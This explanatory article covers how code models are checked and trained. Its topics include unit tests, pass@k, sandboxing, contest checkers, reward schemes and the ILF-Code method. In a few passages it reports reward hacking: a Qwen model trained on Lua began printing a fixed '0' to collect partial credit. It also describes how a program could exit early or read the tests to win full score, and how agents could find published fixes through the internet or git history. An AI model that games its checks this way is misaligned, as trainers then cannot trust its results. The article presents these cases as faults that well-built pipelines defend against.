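# Checking generated code by rules and by running it: verifiers for training code models, and the ILF-Code method

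## Background: checking programs by rule and by running them

A code model is a language model that writes programs. It takes a description of what a program should do and produces the program's text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the simplest setting, the description is a sentence or two and the program is a single function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, used tasks of this kind. The model received a function's name, its inputs and a short comment on its purpose, and had to write the rest. Newer systems edit whole software projects. Both uses require checking whether the code does what the description asks, and training a model requires many thousands of these checks.

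Trainers of code models usually use a program to decide whether the output is correct. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, the model writes programs, a test suite runs them, and the model receives a reward for each one that passes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that this treats a pass as ground truth, so the quality of the tests matters a great deal.

### A task, its tests and a wrong program

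In *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023), Chen, Scheurer and colleagues introduce a method that trains a code model on repaired versions of its own failed programs. They call it Imitation learning from Language Feedback, or ILF, and its code version later became known as ILF-Code. One of the tasks they print asks for a Python function that returns the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The task comes with an example: for [10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7] the answer is 37, which is 7 + 10 + 20. Here is a faulty attempt:

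```
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The program sorts the list and adds the first three entries. On the published example it correctly returns 37. On [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] it returns -1 + 0 + 5 = 4, but the right answer is 5 + 6 + 7 = 18, because the description specifies positive numbers and the program doesn't exclude the others. Tests on lists of only positive numbers can't reveal this error, however many are run.

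A unit test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program on a chosen input and checks the result. In Python it is often a single line:

```
assert sum_three_smallest_nums([10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7]) == 37
assert sum_three_smallest_nums([-1, 0, 5, 6, 7]) == 18
```

An assert statement does nothing if its condition holds and raises an error if it doesn't. A task's test suite is the set of tests that decide whether a program passes the task. Chen and colleagues write the verdict as a function EVAL(x, t), which equals 1 if program x passes every test in the suite for task t, and 0 otherwise. The faulty program gets a 1 if the suite contains only the first test above, and a 0 if it contains both.

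The ILF experiments use tasks from Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a set of 974 Python tasks for beginners that Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) published in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. Each task has a short description, three tests and a reference solution (or gold solution), which is a program known to solve the task.

Experiments differ in how many of the tests they show the model. Austin and colleagues put the tests into the prompt, partly because a one-sentence description rarely specifies the function's name or the form of its output. The ILF experiments show the model one test and hold back the other two. The faulty program above passes the test in its prompt, so the held-back tests have to catch it.

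### Why training needs an automatic judge

A person who reads those three lines can spot the missing condition in seconds, but there are too many programs to check by hand. To score a model on MBPP, Austin and colleagues sampled 80 programs for each of 500 test tasks, or 40,000 programs for one evaluation of one model. The reinforcement learning runs in *ExecVerify* (2026) sample eight programs per task for 500 steps, so even with one task per step there would be 4,000 programs to check. In *Search, Verify and Feedback*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain that human feedback is too slow and too expensive to collect for every output a model samples during training, so automatic judges stand in for it.

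The automatic check that needs the least computation compares a program's text with the text of the reference solution. Researchers did this for years with scores such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short word sequences that two texts share. These scores work badly for code because many different programs do the same thing. The faulty function above needs only one extra line, to drop every number that isn't above zero, so it shares nearly all its text with a correct version. Another correct program might loop through the list and pick out the smallest positive number three times. It would share very little of that text, so a text score would rank it below the faulty program.

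Chen and colleagues checked this on Codex's output by computing BLEU scores for the model's programs against the reference solutions. The scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. Chen and colleagues argued for running unit tests instead, mainly because human developers already judge code this way, and most organizations let new code into a project only once it passes its tests. That is a good argument for using tests rather than BLEU, but a weaker one for using tests alone, since developers also read each other's code before they accept it.

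Code is attractive for testing training methods for the same reason. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) say in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the journal version of the ILF work, that they chose code generation partly because it offers a precise reward function, namely whether the program is functionally correct. "Precise" is fair if it means that the verdict is clear-cut. But the function only computes whether the program passes the test suite, and the faulty program would pass a suite that contained no zero or negative numbers.

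### Rule-based and code-interpreter verifiers

A verifier is any procedure that judges a model's outputs and gives verdicts that trainers use to select or reward those outputs. A November 2024 survey by Guan and colleagues splits the training that follows pre-training into three stages: search (sample candidate outputs), verify (judge them) and feedback (use the verdicts to improve the model). It then classifies verifiers by the form of the verdict, how much of the output each verdict covers, whether a program or a model produces the verdict, and whether the verifier itself needs training.

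A rule-based verifier checks the text of an output against fixed rules. For code, it typically checks that the text parses as valid Python and has the required format, without running the program. A code-interpreter verifier runs the program and judges what it does. The table gives Guan and colleagues' entries for both, with the outcome reward model (a model trained to judge finished outputs) for contrast.

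| Verifier | Form of verdict | Part of the output judged | Source of verdict | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | yes/no, text | a reasoning step or the whole output | fixed program | no |
| Code interpreter | yes/no, score, text | a token, a reasoning step or the whole output | fixed program | no |
| Outcome reward model | yes/no, score, ranking, text | the whole output | trained model | yes |

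EVAL gives a yes/no verdict. *ExecVerify* scores a program by the fraction of tests it passes, so the faulty program, which fails under EVAL, would earn 0.5 on the two-test suite above. A text verdict could be the error message from the failed assert statement. Chen and colleagues use the yes/no verdict, and note that a reward could also draw on compiler output or on stack traces, the reports Python prints when a program crashes.

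Trainers often combine the two kinds of check. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a rule first checks for a marked-off block of Python code in the model's answer. An answer without one gets a penalty of -0.25; otherwise, the reward depends on the unit tests. The faulty program would pass any rule of this sort, since it parses, has the right function name and looks like a solution. Finding the bug requires running the program on a list containing zero or a negative number.

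Guan and colleagues describe program-based verifiers as consistent and easy to interpret but potentially inflexible, and model-based ones as more adaptable but less certain and more expensive. Both are used for code. *CodeMidas* (2026) trains coding agents on test results alone, and also lists systems that combine tests with a learned verifier or don't run tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) sorts verifiers by what they compare an output with, and observes that every group relies on a trusted answer key or test. Program-based verifiers need no extra training, but for code, somebody has to write the tests or the program that generates them.

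Guan and colleagues' overview of training methods lists ILF-Code as "Rule-based & Code interpreter" with imitation learning, which here means that the model trains to copy outputs the verifiers have selected as good. Other code methods in the overview, such as RLTF and PPOCoder, use a code interpreter with reinforcement learning, where the verifier's verdict serves as a reward. In ILF-Code, the code interpreter is clearly EVAL. The rule-based part is probably a filter on text. Among other conditions, the experimenters kept a human-written repair only if its edit distance from the original program (the number of single-character changes between them) was less than half the length of the longer of the two.

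### False positives and false negatives

A test suite can be wrong in two directions. A false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, like the three-line function under a suite of all-positive lists. A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the corresponding rates:

- false-positive rate = wrong programs accepted ÷ all wrong programs
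- false-negative rate = correct programs rejected ÷ all correct programs

The share of wrong programs that the tests accept is easy to confuse with the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 are wrong and 20 are correct, and the tests accept 8 of the wrong ones and 19 of the correct ones. The false-positive rate is 8/80, or 10%, and the false-negative rate is 1/20, or 5%. Yet 8 of the 27 accepted programs are wrong, or about 30%. This last figure matters when training a model on the accepted programs, and it rises as the tasks get harder for the model, even if the tests stay the same.

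Measuring either rate requires knowing which programs are really correct, and the tests being evaluated can't establish that. Researchers therefore use a stricter check, such as MBPP+, which has roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task where the original MBPP has three. Stricter checks still have limits. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* cautions that a false-positive rate of zero in its evaluation applies only to the cases it generated, not to every possible program.

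These errors also repeat, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* stresses. A fixed suite that accepts a wrong program will normally accept it every time the model writes it, so sampling more programs doesn't average the error away.

False negatives usually come from descriptions that leave some behavior unspecified. The three-lowest-numbers task, for example, doesn't define what to do with a list that has only two positive numbers. One programmer might return their sum and another might raise an error, and a test written for one will reject the other. Austin and colleagues found such cases when they inspected MBPP. Some descriptions were ambiguous, and some reference solutions did things nobody would guess from the description, such as converting a decimal number to a whole number before returning it, and the tests expected the whole number.

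They then edited and checked 426 of the tasks by hand. On 100 tasks that exist in both versions, performance rose from 63% on the originals to 79% on the edited ones, a large jump given that the model didn't change. Not all of the 16-point gain comes from removing false negatives, because the editing also made the descriptions clearer and so made the tasks easier.

### Pass@k

The standard measure of a code model is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests of a task. The obvious way to measure it is to sample k programs per task and count the tasks with at least one pass, but the result varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues, in the Codex paper, instead sample a larger number n of programs for each task, count the number c that pass, and compute

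$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k programs from the n, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k that all failed. The fraction is therefore the chance that k programs drawn at random all fail, and one minus the fraction is the chance that at least one succeeds. The symbol in front means the average over tasks.

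Say a model writes 10 programs for a task and 3 pass. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten programs, and 21 ways to pick two of the seven failures. So pass@1 is 3/10, and pass@2 is 1 - 21/45, or about 0.53. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut of computing pass@2 from pass@1, as 1 - (1 - 0.3)² = 0.51, is biased. They used 200 programs per task to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100.

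A high pass@k at large k helps a user only if there is a way to pick out a working program. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the paper's 164 tasks with a single sample. With 100 samples per task, choosing the one the model gave the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%. Choosing a program that passed the tests solved 77.5%, so most of the benefit of the extra samples depended on having the tests.

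Any errors in the test results carry over to pass@k, because c counts passing programs rather than correct programs. If one of the three passing programs in the small example were the faulty function from the start of this section, the true count would be 2, and pass@2 should be 1 - 28/45, or about 0.38, instead of 0.53.

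## Writing the checks and running the program

The builder of a code verifier usually puts the checks that need the least compute first, so that a program that can't start never reaches the sandbox (a closed-off environment for running untrusted code). The builder then writes tests, tries them on a reference solution, and sets up the system that runs them on thousands of programs. A mistake at any of these steps can make a correct program fail, and mistakes in that system are the hardest to notice.

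### Rules that need no execution

A code model's answer often includes an explanation as well as code, so the verifier first has to pull out the program. The code sits in one or more blocks fenced off by lines of three backticks. In *Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning model, the verifier takes the first such block in the final answer. An answer without a block gets no reward and no further grading. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) also relies on the fences, with different labels for Python and C++. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an extractor that also accepts loose fragments and whole scripts.

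Extraction can fail even when the program is fine. If a model shows an example call in one block and defines the function in the next, a rule that takes the first block extracts only the example, and every test fails. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from Huawei's training of coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands in a loop. In one run, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the parser didn't match the way the model wrote its commands. From the rewards alone, the model would have seemed unable to solve anything.

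After extracting the code, the verifier parses or compiles it. Python's parser only checks grammar, so a program that parses can still be wrong in other ways. For example, if a programmer misspells `lst` as `lts`, the function still parses but crashes when a test calls it. A C++ compiler also rejects undeclared names and many mismatched types. Mistral's verifier gives it ten seconds. A program that doesn't parse can't run, so the verifier can safely reject it as long as the parser's version matches the code.

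Tests call a function by its name, so another common rule looks for that name in the parsed program:

```
tree = ast.parse(code)
names = {n.name for n in tree.body if isinstance(n, ast.FunctionDef)}
ok = "sum_three_smallest_nums" in names
```

This rule checks that a function with the right name exists, but not what the function does. It's also slightly too strict, because it rejects programs in which the function is written as an expression and assigned to a name. Python allows this, and the tests would accept such a program.

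A search of the same tree can find forbidden imports, such as `os` or `subprocess`, which give a program access to files and other processes. This works for enforcing a condition of the task, such as a ban on a certain library. For security, though, a sandbox has to block access to files, because a program can build a module's name while it runs, as in `__import__("o" + "s")`, and the search won't find it.

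### Four assertions for one small task

The simplest test is an assertion about one function call. Four of them make a reasonable suite for the three-lowest-numbers task:

```
assert sum_three_smallest_nums([10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7]) == 37
assert sum_three_smallest_nums([-1, 0, 5, 6, 7]) == 18
assert sum_three_smallest_nums([4, 4, 1, 9]) == 9
assert sum_three_smallest_nums([5, 3]) == 8
```

The smallest number in the published example comes last, so a program that adds the first three entries without sorting returns 60 and fails. A program that prints the sum instead of returning it also fails.

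The list [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] exposes the faulty three-line function, which returns 4. It includes a zero as well as a negative number because a program that drops negatives but keeps zero would pass on a list without a zero. On this list, that program returns 0 + 5 + 6 = 11.

The list [4, 4, 1, 9] contains 4 twice. A programmer who removes repeats first, perhaps by turning the list into a Python set, gets 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The description refers to numbers from a list, which suggests that both 4s count, and the repaired program that Chen and colleagues published counts both.

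The description doesn't say what should happen when a list has fewer than three positive numbers, as in [5, 3]. The repaired program keeps the positive numbers, sorts them and adds up the first three. Python slices a shorter list without raising an error, so the result is 8. Probably nobody chose this behavior deliberately. A program that raises an error instead is just as defensible, but it fails this assertion.

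The builder can delete the assertion or add a sentence to the description: "If the list has fewer than three positive numbers, return the sum of those it has." Adding the sentence seems better here, because careless programs crash on short lists. A program that removes the smallest number three times, for example, fails on [5, 3] when the list runs empty. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks from open-source projects, and kept 184 tasks with requirements added to their descriptions. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the model's passes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

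Even with the extra sentence, the suite accepts some wrong programs. For example, a program that keeps only numbers of at least 1 passes all four assertions, but on [0.5, 1, 2, 3] it returns 6 instead of 3.5.

### Contest problems and checker programs

Programming contests test whole programs rather than functions. The program reads text from standard input and prints to standard output, and a test is a pair of files, one with the input and one with the expected output. Such tests work for any programming language. AM-Thinking-v1's training data contains both kinds of test, and the ScaleBox system handles assertions as well.

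Some of the expected outputs in archives of contest problems are wrong. Mistral's team ran every available solution on every test and discarded the tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. Where the solutions agreed but none matched the stored output, the team assumed it was wrong and replaced it with the most common result. The method depends on different programmers not making the same mistake, which is plausible for a problem with many solutions but less so for one with two or three.

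The usual check compares the output with the expected text, character by character or nearly so. This fails when more than one output is correct. If the small task asked for the three numbers themselves, in any order, then "5 6 7" and "7 5 6" would both be correct for [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7], but the file of expected output can hold only one of them.

Decimal numbers cause trouble too. In Python 3.11, `sum([0.1, 0.2, 0.3])` returns 0.6000000000000001. Python 3.12 has a more accurate version of `sum` and returns 0.6. An exact comparison with 0.6 would therefore reject a correct program under Python 3.11 but accept it under 3.12.

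Contest organizers solve this with a checker, also called a special judge, which is a small program that reads the input, the expected output and the contestant's output, and decides by the rules of the problem. It would sort both lists before comparing them in the any-order variant, and allow a small error for decimals. *CodeContests+* (2025) argues for a checker on every problem and supplies ready-made ones for the ordinary cases.

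To measure how often exact comparison is wrong, Zheng and colleagues had a language model go through 34,757 Python problems and pick out those that need a checker. It picked 14.57% of them. About four fifths of these allow several correct outputs, and the rest need a tolerance for decimals. Exact comparison rejected 59.01% of the reference solutions to these problems. Reference solutions should pass by definition, so the stored outputs presumably came from other, equally correct programs.

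Writing thousands of checkers by hand is slow, so Zheng and colleagues had language models write them. They compared the results with human-written checkers on 27 hard contest problems, using 269 correct and 260 incorrect submissions. Depending on the model, the generated checkers accepted 90.0% to 96.3% of the correct submissions and 11.5% to 15.8% of the incorrect ones. Exact comparison never accepts a wrong answer to a test input if the expected output is right, because the program has to print that same output. A generated checker removes many false negatives but adds some false positives, and whether that's a good trade depends on the problem. ScaleBox saves computing time by running the checker only when the exact comparison fails.

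### Repository tasks and the admission check

For tasks from real software projects, the tests usually exist already. A developer who fixes a bug on GitHub typically submits a pull request, a proposed change that contains the fix and new tests for it. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) describes its pipeline for turning pull requests into tasks. The pipeline separates the change into a fix patch and a test patch, restores the project to its state before the fix, and builds a container (a package of files, libraries and settings in which programs run isolated from the rest of the machine) with one script that runs the tests. The agent gets the bug report and the old code and has to write its own fix.

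Such a suite contains fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, and pass-to-pass tests, which pass before and after the fix and guard against a repair that breaks something else. If the faulty three-line function belonged to a project, the assertion with -1 and 0 would be a fail-to-pass test. The other three would be pass-to-pass tests, because the faulty function already gets those lists right.

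Before adding a task to the collection, the builder runs an admission check to confirm that the fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and that the whole suite passes with the reference solution. Du and colleagues inspected tasks from an existing collection and found that in about 2.5% of them, the grading script itself applied the reference patch, so the verdict didn't depend on the agent's work. Running the tests on the old code should expose this fault, because they would pass when they should fail.

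The check is useful only if the tests run. A test command can finish without an error because it found no tests at all. In the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT Team warns that checks based on exit codes or a glance at the logs let through environments with this problem. Its build system instead reads the test tool's structured report and accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear and repeated runs give the same results. Nearly a tenth of the tests can still be missing. Even with templates and a library of earlier successes, the system could build a working environment for only 57.2% of projects, up from 16.5%. The team built more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages.

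An admission check runs only two programs, the old code and the reference solution, so it doesn't show how the tests treat any others. Zhang and colleagues point out that passing the check shows that the reward is attainable, but not that every correct fix earns it or that only correct fixes do. The small task illustrates both gaps. A suite with only the first two assertions passes the check, because the faulty function fails the suite and the repaired one passes, but the suite also accepts the program that drops repeated numbers. If we add the assertion about [5, 3] without the extra sentence in the description, the suite still passes the check, but it now rejects a program that reasonably raises an error.

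In real projects, the second kind of fault is common. For example, one SWE-Gym task from DVC, a tool for managing versions of data, has a test that relies on an internal method and an internal flag that don't appear in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses other names fails. Zhang and colleagues used language models to judge the fail-to-pass tests of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 1,091 of the tasks, or 55%, had a test that rejects correct fixes. For each suspect test, the models also had to write an alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it, though whether that fix was a reasonable reading of the bug report was still the models' judgment. SWE-Gym had admitted all of these tasks after checking them against the reference fix.

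The KwaiKAT Team tries to prevent such mismatches by rewriting the task description. Its pipeline uses the fix and the tests to determine what behavior the tests require and which names a solution must use, and includes both in the new description. The drawback is that the agent gets more information than a typical bug report would contain.

### Running the program

A basic test runner takes about twenty lines of Python. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one that writes the program and its tests into a temporary folder, starts the test tool pytest, and waits up to three seconds. The runner returns 1 if the process ends with exit code 0, which by convention means success, and 0 otherwise. According to a comment in the code, real use needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits and network isolation.

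The warning is justified. The program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so it could delete their files. It can also read the tests, which are in the same folder. It could end the process with exit code 0 before any test has run, and the runner would return the maximum score.

Real pipelines therefore isolate each program. Du and colleagues start a fresh container for every attempt, so nothing left over from one attempt can affect the next. The pipeline in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) uses firejail, a lighter Linux tool that restricts what a process can access. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) isolates project environments without containers, running 128 in parallel for each model update (16 tasks with eight attempts each).

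Time and memory limits stop endless loops and runaway programs. These limits vary widely between pipelines, partly because the tasks differ. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write programs and another to write tests, allows ten seconds per execution, while agents working on whole projects get minutes.

| Source | Time limits | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | 10 s to compile C++, 4 s per test | 20 tests per program, 300 MB of memory per test |
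| *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* | three times the reference solution's running time, but at least 10 s and at most 30 s | firejail sandbox |
| *Code-A1* | 10 s per execution | up to five retries if the sandbox fails |
| *SWE-MiniSandbox* | 60 s per command, 300 s for the agent's whole attempt | 128 environments in parallel |
| Zhang and colleagues (audit of tasks) | 900 s per command | 2 processors, 8 GB of memory, no network |

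Mistral's verifier draws its 20 tests at random from a larger pool, but uses the same 20 for all answers to a task in the same group. Otherwise one answer could score higher than another just because its tests were easier.

Checking speed also matters, because the model's expensive processors may sit idle while the tests run. Zheng and colleagues timed ScaleBox on 8,192 contest problems. One machine with 64 processor cores finished in 208 seconds, compared with 549 seconds for SandboxFusion, the older system ScaleBox builds on. Much of the difference comes from running each program's tests in parallel. Three machines took 132 seconds, which is only about 1.6 times faster than one.

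Most pipelines also cut off the network, because an agent with internet access can look up the published fix, and a test that depends on an outside server can fail whenever that server is down. Du and colleagues block outgoing connections with a firewall that the agent lacks permission to change, and put everything the tests need into the container beforehand. The Qwen Team switches the network off for tasks that don't need it.

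An agent can also find the answer in the project's own history. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, stores every version of a project, so a careless copy includes the versions made after the bug was fixed. The Qwen Team deletes these later versions, and Zhang and colleagues cut the history off at the version the task starts from. Du and colleagues collapse the whole history into a single entry while the agent works, then restore it for grading. When Cursor, a maker of coding tools, sealed the history and restricted internet access on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the score of the model Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

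The tests and the grading script need the same protection. Du and colleagues' system keeps the tests out of the container while the agent works. It adds them only for grading, after undoing any changes the agent made to test files. For a single function, the equivalent is a separate process that holds the expected values, sends inputs to the program and reads back its results.

Finally, the builder should control every source of randomness. If a test generates random inputs, it needs a fixed seed, a starting number that makes the generator produce the same sequence every time. A source that is easier to miss is the order of a set of strings in Python, which can change between runs unless the builder sets the environment variable `PYTHONHASHSEED`. A test that relies on that order may pass on one run and fail on the next.

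### How right programs fail

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Besides randomness, the usual causes are clocks, network connections, and concurrent tasks that finish in varying order. Small failure rates add up when every test has to pass. If each of 20 tests fails a correct program 1% of the time, independently of the others, the program fails the suite with probability 1 - 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

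Builders look for flaky tests by running the reference solution several times and dropping the tests whose results change. Zhang and colleagues removed tasks with flaky fail-to-pass tests in this stage of their audit, along with tasks whose tests need the network. Repeated runs mostly catch the flakiest tests, because a test that fails 1% of the time will still pass ten runs in a row about 90% of the time.

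Time limits cause a different kind of error, because a program can time out for several reasons. It may be stuck in an endless loop, it may use a slow but correct method, or the machine may be busy. Contest problems usually state a time limit, so a program too slow to meet it has failed part of the task. The three-lowest-numbers task sets no limit, so a program can be slow and still be correct.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* sets the time limit at three times the reference solution's running time, up to a cap of 30 seconds. This helps with slow problems, but the cap reduces the margin on the problems where the tests take longest. If the reference takes 5 seconds, the limit is 15 seconds. If it takes 12 seconds, the limit is 30 seconds instead of 36, so a correct program gets only 2.5 times the reference's running time.

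A busy machine can use up that margin. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, needed precise running times at Meta because they wanted to reward programs for being fast. They first ran the programs on the training machines, where the programs competed with the model for computing power. When the same programs were rerun on the same tests, their speed rank against a fixed set of human solutions changed by 41.2 percentage points on average. Moving the runs to a separate cluster and isolating each program made the timings stable enough to use. Most pipelines only check whether a program finishes in time, which is far less sensitive to such variation. But for a program that normally runs close to the limit, variation on this scale decides whether it passes.

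Memory limits can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. When the system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended amount, the rate was 2.1%, and without a cap it was 0.5%.

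The success rate didn't rise in proportion as these errors fell. It barely changed as the memory limit rose to three times the recommended amount, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that, it rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, because agents could now use methods that had previously needed too much memory. A generous limit therefore changes which solutions can succeed, as well as preventing crashes. The experiment measured finished models, but training with the same limits would presumably reward solutions that use little memory and penalize those that use a lot.

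The KwaiKAT Team gives the clearest account of what such faults do during training. Its early runs crashed often or improved slowly, and the team spent considerable effort adjusting the learning algorithm. Then it checked a sample of attempts and found that roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Nearly full disks slowed the machines until 6% to 7% of attempts timed out. Wrongly set environment variables corrupted the verdicts on another 6% to 7% of samples, in effect turning passes into failures and failures into passes. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. The team also changed other things between the two model versions, so the sandbox repairs may not explain all of the improvement.

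A pipeline can reduce the harm from infrastructure failures by handling them separately from wrong answers. Du and colleagues measured each stage of 3,699 attempts. The median grading time was 4.1 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. They therefore set a separate time limit for each stage, so that a slow start doesn't reduce the agent's working time. They also exclude attempts that end in an infrastructure failure from training, which removed between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts, depending on the agent software. Many of these were timeouts, so the rule probably also discards some attempts in which the machine worked properly and the agent was just slow.

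Records of why each attempt ended can help show whether a low score reflects the model or the task setup. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the score on held-out tasks dropped from 0.556 to 0.150, but only 60 of the 172 attempts had reached the tests. The rest had stopped earlier because of faults in setting up the tasks. Without the records, the drop could be mistaken for the model forgetting how to program.

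*Code-A1* instead uses a script that checks the sandbox every 30 seconds and restarts it if necessary, and it retries a failed execution up to five times, a minute apart. If the sandbox still doesn't respond, the program scores zero. The paper argues that this is harmless because the training method compares the samples for a task with one another, so if all of them score zero, the model learns nothing from that task. That holds when the sandbox is down for the whole group, but if it fails for one program out of eight, that program is treated as a wrong answer when compared with the others, even if it was right.

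Builders can catch these faults early by rerunning a few reference solutions in the middle of training, under full load and with the same limits as the model's programs. The share that fail directly estimates how often the checking system fails a correct program. Builders normally run reference solutions only once, during the admission check, when the machines may be lightly loaded.

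## From test results to a training signal

Training on test results makes the model more likely to write some programs and less likely to write others. The trainer first has to turn each test report into a number, then choose a method for using that number to update the model.

### Scoring one program

The simplest score is EVAL itself: 1 if a program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. A trainer can also use the share of tests passed, or grade failures by kind. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, an early system from Salesforce that trained code models by reinforcement learning, chose these grades:

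- -1.0 if the program doesn't compile
- -0.6 if it crashes when the tests run
- -0.3 if it runs but fails any test
- +1.0 if it passes all tests

Suppose a model writes five programs for the three-lowest-numbers task, and the suite consists of the four assertions from the previous section.

| Program | Tests passed | All or nothing | Share passed | CodeRL grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't parse | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | -1.0 |
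| Crashes on a misspelled name | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | -0.6 |
| Returns 8 for every list | 1 of 4 | 0 | 0.25 | -0.3 |
| Faulty three-line function | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0.75 | -0.3 |
| Correct program | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | +1.0 |

The all-or-nothing score is the usual choice in reinforcement learning for code, according to *RefineRL* (2026), which trains models for programming contests. Its advantage is that a model gets no reward for a program that fails a test. But the first four programs all score 0, even though the first doesn't parse and the faulty function needs only one more line. A model that rarely solves a task therefore gets little guidance from this score.

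The share of tests passed does separate these programs, but it gives the faulty function three quarters of the full reward for handling the easy lists. Three of the four assertions contain only positive numbers, so a program that ignores the word "positive" fails only one. The score depends on how many tests the builder happened to write for each case. With sixteen more lists of positive numbers, the same wrong program would score 0.95.

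*RefineRL* tries to limit this by counting only the tests passed before the first failure, and squaring their share. If k* is that number and |T| the number of tests in the suite, the reward is

$$R = \left(\frac{k^*}{|T|}\right)^2$$

Squaring makes early tests count less than later ones. With four tests, passing the first adds 0.06 to the reward and passing the last adds 0.44. This makes sense if the hard tests come last, but in our suite the list with -1 and 0 comes second. The faulty function therefore earns 0.06, but it would earn 0.56 if that list came last.

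*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* compares rewarding the share of tests passed with an all-or-nothing reward, across several base models and learning algorithms. Models learned faster at first with the pass-rate reward. By the end of training, they had slightly higher pass@1 but lower pass@k at larger k. Models solved nearly the same training tasks under both rewards, with only 97 tasks solved under one and not the other. Partial credit therefore seems to speed up early training without helping the model solve harder problems.

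Grading code by how it fails gives a weak model an easier first goal, such as writing code that parses. But CodeRL gives the faulty function and the program that always returns 8 the same grade, since both run and fail a test. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses more steps. A program scores 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything, plus up to 0.4 more in proportion to the tests it passes. If our task asked for a whole program that prints its answer, always printing 8 would score 0.7 and the faulty method would score 0.9.

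A model can learn to collect such partial rewards without attempting the task. *Agnostics* (2025) reports training a small model, Qwen 3 4B, to solve contest problems in the programming language Lua. A program that ran cleanly but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2, and one that passed every test earned 1. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one, and the model often announced a "draft" and printed a fixed string such as "0". Printing "0" is so much easier than solving the problem that even a reward of 0.2 did harm, and the model ended up solving fewer problems than one trained without the partial reward.

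All-or-nothing credit therefore looks like the better default, at least for a model that already solves some of its tasks. Partial credit is safer when each step requires real progress. In *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a formal description of a program must pass a proof checker before it can earn credit from synthesized tests.

### Imitation, pairs and reinforcement

The simplest way to train on these scores is filtered imitation, also called rejection sampling fine-tuning. The trainer samples many programs, discards those that fail, and trains the model to reproduce the rest as if a person had written them. This needs only a yes/no verdict and ordinary training software, but the model learns nothing from the failed programs. ILF-Code is a form of filtered imitation that repairs failed programs before filtering.

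Another method trains on pairs, each with a passing and a failing program for the same task. The best-known version is direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here y⁺ is the passing program and y⁻ is the failing one. π is a program's probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds. The loss falls as the passing program becomes more probable relative to the failing one.

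Pairs of passing and failing programs suit code training because a wrong program and its correction can be nearly identical. If both start with the same lines, those lines cancel out of the loss, and training concentrates on what follows the first difference. But the loss depends only on the gap in probability between the two programs, so it can fall even while the passing program becomes less probable, as long as the failing one loses probability faster.

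Reinforcement learning gives each sampled program a coefficient, which can be positive or negative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a model for mathematics, describes all these methods in one scheme. Each method takes the update that would make an output more probable and multiplies it by a coefficient. In filtered imitation, the coefficient is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. In reinforcement learning, it depends on the reward and is usually negative for a failure, so the model also learns what to avoid.

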